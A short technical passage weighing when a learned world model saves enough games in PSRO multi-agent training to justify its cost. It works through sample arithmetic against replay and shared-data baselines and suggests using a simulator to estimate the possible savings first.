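How much a world model saves depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that ordinary PSRO needs 2 million games, sharing data between players reduces this to 1 million, and a world model reduces it to 500,000. If each game takes one second, the model saves about 417 hours compared with ordinary PSRO but only 139 hours compared with shared data. If training and running the model add 200 hours of computing at the same hourly cost, the model is worthwhile only when compared with ordinary PSRO. A fair baseline therefore needs replay, shared data and settings suited to a small number of games.

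A learned model is more likely to be worth training if many responses or reward functions can share it, because the computation used to train it is then spread across them. It also has to predict something the records do not contain, such as the result of a new joint action or how a game unfolds against the current coplayers. If it only predicts one step ahead from recorded situations, replay will probably work as well with less computation. Useful coverage is harder to get with more players, unless the model can treat them partly separately.

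If developers have a simulator of a smaller version of the game, they can test much of this before training a model. They can generate the planned games with the simulator, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did, and see how many real games perfect predictions would save. If the saving is small even then, a learned model is unlikely to be worth training.
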